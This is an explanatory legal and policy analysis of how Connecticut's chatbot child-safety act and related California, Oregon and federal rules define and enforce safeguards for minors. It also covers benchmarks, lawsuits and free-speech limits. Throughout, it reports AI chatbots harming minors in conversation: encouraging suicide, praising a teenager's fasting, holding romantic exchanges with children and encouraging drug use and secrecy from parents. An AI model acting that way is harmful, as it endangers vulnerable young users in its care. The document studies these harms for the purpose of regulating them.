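Benchmarks come closest to measuring what section 6 describes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test conversations with rules for grading the replies. VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and mPACT-ED tests conversations about eating disorders. An operator that used only VERA-MH would not learn how its chatbot handles conversations about diets or drugs.

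SAFE-Teen, the test by Mock and colleagues, covers all three harms. Clinicians with 2 to 26 years' experience reviewed its 22 criteria over 11 rounds. Mock and colleagues compare it with six other benchmarks, which have between 299 and 1,283 test items. Only two of the six score whole conversations, only one uses scenarios written by clinicians, and two consist mostly of adult cases. SAFE-Teen is the only test with every feature in the comparison, but its own creators chose those features. Still, the comparison shows that researchers haven't settled on one test.

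There is no agreed passing score either. If section 6 required zero failures, every model in SAFE-Teen would fail, and the law would amount to the ban that legislators gave up. If it required at least an average score, about half the operators would fail even if they all improved. A fixed limit, such as failing no more than 5% of the criteria on encouraging harm, would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the number and justify it.

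Operators would also have to run the test on their own apps, because Mock and colleagues tested models without an operator's persona, memory or filters. They published their criteria and methods but withheld the full scenarios, partly because some contain requests for suicide methods. Withholding them also makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass. But operators can then run only a similar test, and an attorney general would have to ask whether an operator made its version easier.

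The table sets the main candidates side by side.

| Candidate | Self-harm and suicide | Disordered eating | Alcohol and drugs | Can an outsider measure compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's principles for under-18s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; no permitted failure rate |
| Meta's August 2025 announcement | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Partly; no permitted failure rate |
| Common Sense Media's recommendation | Covered by excluding minors | Covered by excluding minors | Covered by excluding minors | Yes |
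| American Psychological Association's advisory | General advice | General advice | General advice | Hardly |
| ISO/IEC 25389 and IEEE 2089 | No specific rule for replies | No specific rule for replies | No specific rule for replies | Only the company's processes |
| VERA-MH | Yes | No | No | Yes, but no legal passing score |
| SAFE-Teen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no legal passing score |

Nothing in the table is ready to serve as the standard on its own. A workable standard would take its rules from company policies and clinical advice, and use benchmarks to test whether operators' measures work.

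### California's assessments and audits

California's Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from encouraging the listed harms, so *The T.J. Hooper* fits that law much better than it fits Connecticut's act. According to the text on GovBuddy, from July 2027 an operator that admits children must also assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each kind of harm and cite the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify not doing other tests.

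Public benchmarks make results comparable, but a company can train its model on them. The law pushes operators to use public tests and add their own, though it doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a passing score. An operator could report a bad result and still comply if it took and documented steps that reasonably reduced the risk.

Operators must complete their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date. They need another every two years, and also before any major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor must describe the tests used to check whether the operator's protections work and sign the results under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. Any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

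California's legislators weakened the audits as the bill progressed. An earlier version required them every year, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Another would have had the attorney general write rules on auditors' ethics, qualifications and procedures, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, also became law. If it did not, auditors must be independent, cannot be paid according to the audit's result, and must follow "professional auditing standards". Those standards may be no clearer than Connecticut's industry standards on how to check whether a chatbot encourages a child to starve.

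Many of the companies that most need audits are also exempt from them until 2032, because their annual revenue is below $500 million. The recent winning bid for Character.AI's platform was just over $32 million, so its new owner could well be exempt for years unless it has other large businesses. Smaller operators must still do the risk assessments, but no independent auditor has to check them.

Even so, California's law could help define Connecticut's phrase "industry standards". Operators that admit children in California must publish a child safety policy describing how they prevent harm. From mid-2027, Connecticut's attorney general will be able to compare those policies and see which protections most operators describe. The descriptions need only be "high-level", so they may show that an operator has an eating-disorder filter without showing whether it works.

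### An operator with only a suicide filter

Lantern is a fictional start-up whose companion app accepts users aged 13 and over. It rents its model from a larger company. Classifiers check each message and reply for suicide and self-harm, and work well. Lantern has no check for disordered eating, and its persona instructions require the chatbot to celebrate the user's goals. A girl whom Lantern knows to be 15 writes that she has skipped lunch all week. The chatbot tells her to be proud and keep going.

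Under the common-practice reading, the attorney general would compare Lantern with similar operators. Suppose nine of ten comparable apps check for suicide but only three check for disordered eating, while the other seven rely on the safety training of the models they rent. Lantern can argue that it does what most of its rivals do. If three more rivals add an eating-disorder check the following year, the majority shifts and Lantern falls below the standard without having changed anything. Lantern would have to track its competitors' safeguards, which most don't publish in any detail.

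The attorney general could still win on this reading. Section 6 requires measures to prevent each of the listed harms, and a suicide filter does not address disordered eating, such as skipping lunch. Lantern would have to show that the rented model's training counts as a measure that Lantern itself "has instituted". Choosing a model for its safety record might qualify, but Lantern then told it to celebrate whatever the user wanted, which makes a harmful reply more likely.

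Under the expert reading, Lantern almost certainly loses. A psychiatrist who treats adolescents would testify that praising a 15-year-old for a week of skipped meals is dangerous. Researchers have published tests in which chatbots did badly on this subject. Like the radio on a tug, the safeguard was cheap and available, because Lantern already runs classifiers on every reply and could have adapted OpenAI's published classifier policy on harmful body ideals.

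Experts would help Lantern more in a closer case. If Lantern had an eating-disorder check that let through a reply about training for a wrestling match, clinicians might disagree about whether the reply was harmful. They would be much less likely to disagree about the lack of any check.

Lantern's suicide filter wouldn't make Lantern compliant on either reading, because the act doesn't let an operator offset a gap in one area with good work in another. A sensible operator would therefore record, for each harm listed in section 6, what it has done and how it tested the result.

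### Who should write the standard

The case for a flexible phrase is that chatbots change faster than statutes. CCIA argued to legislators that a detailed law on two-factor authentication would soon have gone out of date and might have blocked passkeys, which came later. A chatbot law written a few years ago might similarly have required keyword filters, which miss indirect hints at suicide. Under "industry standards", the duty can become stricter as the technology improves, without a new vote.

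CCIA also argued that practitioners should determine best practices, a point it made while objecting to a working group on the state's own use of AI but extended to AI policy in general. Practitioners do know things that legislators don't, such as how often a classifier blocks a harmless conversation. But CCIA complained in the same letter that vague terms leave companies uncertain, and that even "state of the art" exposes them to second-guessing as technology changes. "Industry standards" is vague in the same way, and Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with section 5 of the act, which doesn't define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices".

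The argument against relying on industry standards is that operators would set the rules they are judged by, and even a large operator's rules may not protect children. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Connecticut's act bans romantic interaction with minors, but it still uses industry standards to assess the measures operators take to prevent it.

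Technology companies have also tried to shape the chatbot laws themselves. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported on similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. They resembled Oregon's new law but generally favoured companies more. Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

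Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that such laws would be "cementing the status quo". Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role.

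This is decent evidence that Google influenced some states' bills, but it doesn't show who wrote Connecticut's phrase. Connecticut wasn't one of the six states, and its act applies more broadly than critics feared bills elsewhere would, because it covers users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors. Lobbying also doesn't always decide the outcome. Colorado required operators to estimate users' ages, which industry groups had warned against in other states.

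Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes that the federal government rely on existing laws, amended where necessary, and reserve new institutions for the most advanced models, so ordinary chatbots would need no new regulatory regime. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this helps Google define which harms deserve special attention. The same worry applies to section 6 on a smaller scale. If most operators treat suicide as a safety problem and dieting as a lifestyle topic, common practice will reflect that choice, and a girl with an eating disorder will get less protection than the legislature promised her.

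Standards can be both flexible and independent of operators. A clinical body or state agency could publish test scenarios for each harm, set a maximum failure rate and revise both every year. Operators would contribute evidence but wouldn't make the final decisions. Connecticut has taken a small step in this direction. Section 33 of the act creates a pilot programme in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five outside organisations to verify compliance with the state's AI and privacy laws, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. A legislative working group must also make recommendations on such organisations by 1 February 2027. But amendment 4418 removed a proposed safe-harbour programme, so passing an outside check doesn't guarantee an operator legal protection under the act.

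Section 6 takes effect a month before the working group reports, so courts may be the first to give "industry standards" a meaning. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings in the growing number of chatbot lawsuits could set standards in practice. A ruling that a chatbot needed a particular safeguard wouldn't bind a Connecticut court interpreting section 6. But if operators across the country responded by adding that safeguard, it would become common practice, and a Connecticut operator without it would struggle to show that it met the industry's standards.

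## Enforcement, lawsuits and constitutional limits

Courts can define "industry standards" only if someone with the right to sue does so. Under section 6 of Connecticut's act, only the attorney general can sue. Oregon relies on injured users to bring cases, and California allows both prosecutors and harmed children to bring them.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Connecticut General Assembly made a breach of section 5 or 6 an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Neither section sets a penalty, so the state's general consumer protection law applies, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop the practice and to impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the operator knew or should have known that it was breaking the law.

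| Law | Who can act | What they can claim | Must someone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, sections 5 and 6 | Attorney general | Court order; up to $5,000 per wilful violation | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more; court order | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional | No |
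| California, Adam's Law | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages; court order | Yes |

New York's penalties may be higher. The bill its legislature passed in June allowed fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

Suppose an operator serves 1,000 minors in each of Connecticut, California and Oregon without any suicide safeguard. If a Connecticut court counted each minor as one wilful violation, the penalty could reach $5 million. California prosecutors could seek $5 million for negligence or $15 million for an intentional violation. In Oregon, if 20 injured users each claimed the minimum for one violation, the operator would owe them $20,000 plus any legal fees the court awarded. If a user died, the operator could owe far more, because Oregon's act does not cap actual damages.

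The Oregon Legislative Assembly did not define what counts as one violation. A user who received 50 harmful messages might claim $50,000 if each message is a violation, or $1,000 if the missing safeguard is a single violation.

According to the text on GovBuddy, a child in California can sue over a missing crisis protocol, the default settings or a prohibited reply, but not over a missing age check, risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A teenager could probably sue if a chatbot coached them into an eating disorder, but could not if it merely upset them.

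Connecticut's approach protects operators from weak lawsuits and lets one office develop a consistent view of the law. But if that office is busy or uninterested, nobody else can enforce section 6. Families can still bring ordinary injury suits, and a difference in drafting may help them. Section 5 states that it provides no basis for a private lawsuit, while section 6 has no such sentence. The word "solely" probably still rules out a direct claim under section 6. In a negligence suit, however, courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness, and a family could more easily cite section 6 than section 5 for that purpose.

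### Injury suits without a chatbot law

The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued under ordinary injury law, which doesn't depend on any chatbot statute. Their lawyers had several kinds of claim to choose from:

- **Negligence:** the company failed to take reasonable care, and its failure caused the injury.
- **Defective design:** the product was unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.
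- **Failure to warn:** the company didn't tell users or parents about a danger it knew or should have known about.
- **Wrongful death and survival:** the relatives claim for their own loss, and the dead person's estate claims for what that person suffered before dying.

The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so the family can win on strict liability even if a jury decides that OpenAI was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, explains that the Raines allege ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts also let a family argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer alternative. In this case, an obvious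 alternative is a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide methods.

The hardest part of a family's case is proving causation, which generally means showing that the product was a substantial factor in the death. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so a defendant's earlier conduct did not legally count as its cause. Many courts now make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or when it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct.

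OpenAI has contested both causation and foreseeability. In the Raine case, it points to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when a user has told the chatbot about a suicide plan and the company's classifiers have flagged the messages.

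OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported. A company can usually reduce its liability by proving that a customer misused the product, but less so if it could foresee the misuse. It is very easy to foresee that teenagers will confide in a chatbot that answers warmly, even if doing so counts as misuse.

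Connecticut's attorney general can bring a case under section 6 without proving what caused a teenager's death. The attorney general must prove that the operator served a user it had reason to believe was a minor, and that its safeguards fell short.

### The Garcia ruling

The most important decision so far came on 21 May 2025 in Megan Garcia's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the suit before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim, so the judge made no finding about what caused Sewell Setzer's death.

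The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character.AI was not a product. To support the First Amendment argument, they compared the app's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway answered that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Futurism reported.

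Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left Character.AI free to raise the argument again. Mealey's (2025), a legal news service, overstated the decision by summarising it as holding that the outputs are not protected speech. Conway also found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to a news report carried by MTSU, a university in Tennessee.

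On the second argument, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the user encounters the defect only as words. An operator can argue that the claim is about what the chatbot expressed, and a family can argue that better training or a filter would have prevented the harmful messages.

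The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let claims against Google continue, including one that it had aided Character.AI, partly because Google staff had warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected that the court could not yet consider anything Google had done since to correct the problem. This fairly describes the limits of an early ruling, and a trial would have tested his objection.

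FIRE, a foundation that campaigns for free speech, had asked for an immediate appeal. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to one after losing a motion to dismiss, according to FIRE's page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties then settled without a trial, so no appeals court appears to have reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow it but don't have to.

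Rulings since then have been mostly procedural. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found too little overlap with related state cases to justify waiting for them. OpenAI must therefore defend similar claims in state and federal courts, which could disagree about whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether the chatbot is a product.

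### State attorneys general

Attorneys general also acted without waiting for chatbot laws. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI.

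Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI is an example of a state using older laws to sue a chatbot company. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the complaint also names the founders and accuses the company of marketing the app as safe for young users. This kind of deception claim depends on what the company told parents, so it may be easier to prove than a claim about what caused a particular injury.

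A penalty may be worth little if the operator is bankrupt. Character.AI has filed for Chapter 11 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If Kentucky wins its case against the company, it will have to claim alongside the other creditors to collect a fine.

The states also tried to bind whoever bought the platform. The 40 attorneys general who intervened alleged that its chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They set nine conditions for a buyer. The standard sale contract filed in November contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The judge had already indicated that he would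 overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale, although he could still add protections to the order approving it. The winning bidder has promised to maintain "high safety and privacy standards" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*), but a promise in a press release is hard to enforce unless users rely on it and the company breaks it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

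In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published its findings.

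The FTC's 2026 investigation is more serious for the companies. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation covers consumer protection generally, so it may produce little about minors.

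The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under that power. It typically obtains an order and seeks penalties only if the company breaks it. It can also impose fines under COPPA, but only over the data of children under 13. If a chatbot praised a 15-year-old for fasting, the FTC could at best secure changes that protect later users.

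### Free speech and content limits

Laws that restrict speech because of its content must normally pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Operators' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have their own right to receive speech, and found that studies linking games to aggression showed at most a correlation. The research on chatbots has the same weakness and is thinnest on disordered eating and substance use. A state defending those parts of its law would have to rely on transcripts, tests with simulated users and clinical judgement.

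Character.AI argued in Garcia that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, even when a minor had died by suicide, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit over a song by Ozzy Osbourne. But Osbourne recorded the song for anyone who might buy it, whereas a chatbot responds to what one teenager has just disclosed and can take account of the teenager's age and previous messages.

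Courts have disagreed about punishing people who encourage suicide in private conversations. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on "encouraging" and "advising" suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The Minnesota decision is a problem for any statute that relies on the word "encouraging". But it concerned a criminal law that also protected adults, and states have more room to protect children.

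Whether chatbot output counts as speech is unsettled. The argument against protecting it is that no person chose the words or meant anything by them. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's doubts unfortunate, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people now use AI to communicate and find information. Their concern is reasonable, because if chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. A court can avoid that result by protecting the output while allowing narrow rules for children.

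Under that approach, Connecticut's ban on encouraging self-harm has a decent chance of surviving, because it targets a grave harm and still allows honest discussion. California's limits on "excessive praise" and on encouraging emotional reliance look more vulnerable, since they restrict replies that are harmless to most children. The California Legislature made the provisions of Adam's Law severable, so a court could strike down those two and leave the rest. Operators could separately argue that Connecticut's phrase "industry standards" is too vague to tell them what the law requires.

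No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a companion-chatbot law, but such a challenge is likely. The trade association NetChoice has won orders blocking several state laws on minors' use of social media, though courts have let others take effect.

### Age checks after Paxton

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from minors and the law burdened adults only incidentally. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, a harder test for the state to meet, because adults have a right to view the material and the law makes them identify themselves first.

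The ruling strongly supports age checks for companion apps that produce explicit sexual role-play. This helps Georgia, whose duty to estimate ages applies mainly to such content. It helps Colorado less, because most conversations with a companion chatbot are lawful for a 15-year-old, and the state can't defend its law just by saying that it keeps minors from material they have no right to see. Colorado could answer that it doesn't exclude anyone, and that estimating age from existing data burdens adults less than showing ID. California's option of protecting everyone avoids the age check, but it could raise a different objection, that the state is restricting the replies adults receive in order to protect children.

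### Immunity for user content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has defeated many lawsuits against social media companies. It does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information.

Most lawyers doubt that the immunity applies to chatbot operators, because an operator runs the software that writes each reply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the Daily Journal that OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Courts had rejected the immunity for chatbots by June 2026, according to Stan, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

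Operators have a better argument about personas written by users. If a user writes a character who promotes anorexia, the harmful idea came from that user, much as it would in a social media post. But a user who writes a short description doesn't write the chatbot's replies, and Garcia alleged that custom characters on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

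The immunity may not cover claims about design anyway. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Operators that claim a chatbot's reply as their own protected speech also make it harder to argue that somebody else provided it.

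### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, drug use and other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that he supported its aim, but that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, and that young people needed to learn to use AI safely.

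His reading of the bill was sound, and Connecticut's legislators dropped a similar test from their own bill the following spring. Supporters could fairly answer that a company that can't prevent harmful replies shouldn't sell companion chatbots to children. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed a year later, requires "reasonable measures" instead.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. A typed birth date would not be enough. It would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or self-injury. The bill is simpler to enforce than Connecticut's act because nobody has to decide which safeguards are good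 enough. It is also more exposed to a free-speech challenge because it would cut teenagers off from harmless conversations and require every adult to prove their age.

Other senators have proposed narrower bills:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It would settle by statute the product question that Conway had to decide for herself.
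- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, as Ripon Advance reported in *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

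None of these appears to have become law. The House passed a package of online child safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, some covering chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless".

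The two chambers must also decide whether a federal law would override stricter state laws (pre-emption). ITIF warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. A single national rule would spare a start-up from studying a dozen statutes. But companies also have an interest in a weak national rule, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes their efforts to exempt key products from the state laws.

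Attempts to override state AI laws have failed in Congress so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation to override many of those laws, but exempted state child safety protections from the proposal. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. However, the child safety exemption appears to cover only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a chatbot law.

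The wording of any federal law would determine its effect on Connecticut's law. If Congress sets a minimum standard, section 6 would stay in force wherever it is stricter. A December 2025 House draft of the Kids Online Safety Act would have overridden state laws that "relate to" its provisions. A federal chatbot law with that clause could displace section 6 within months of its taking effect.
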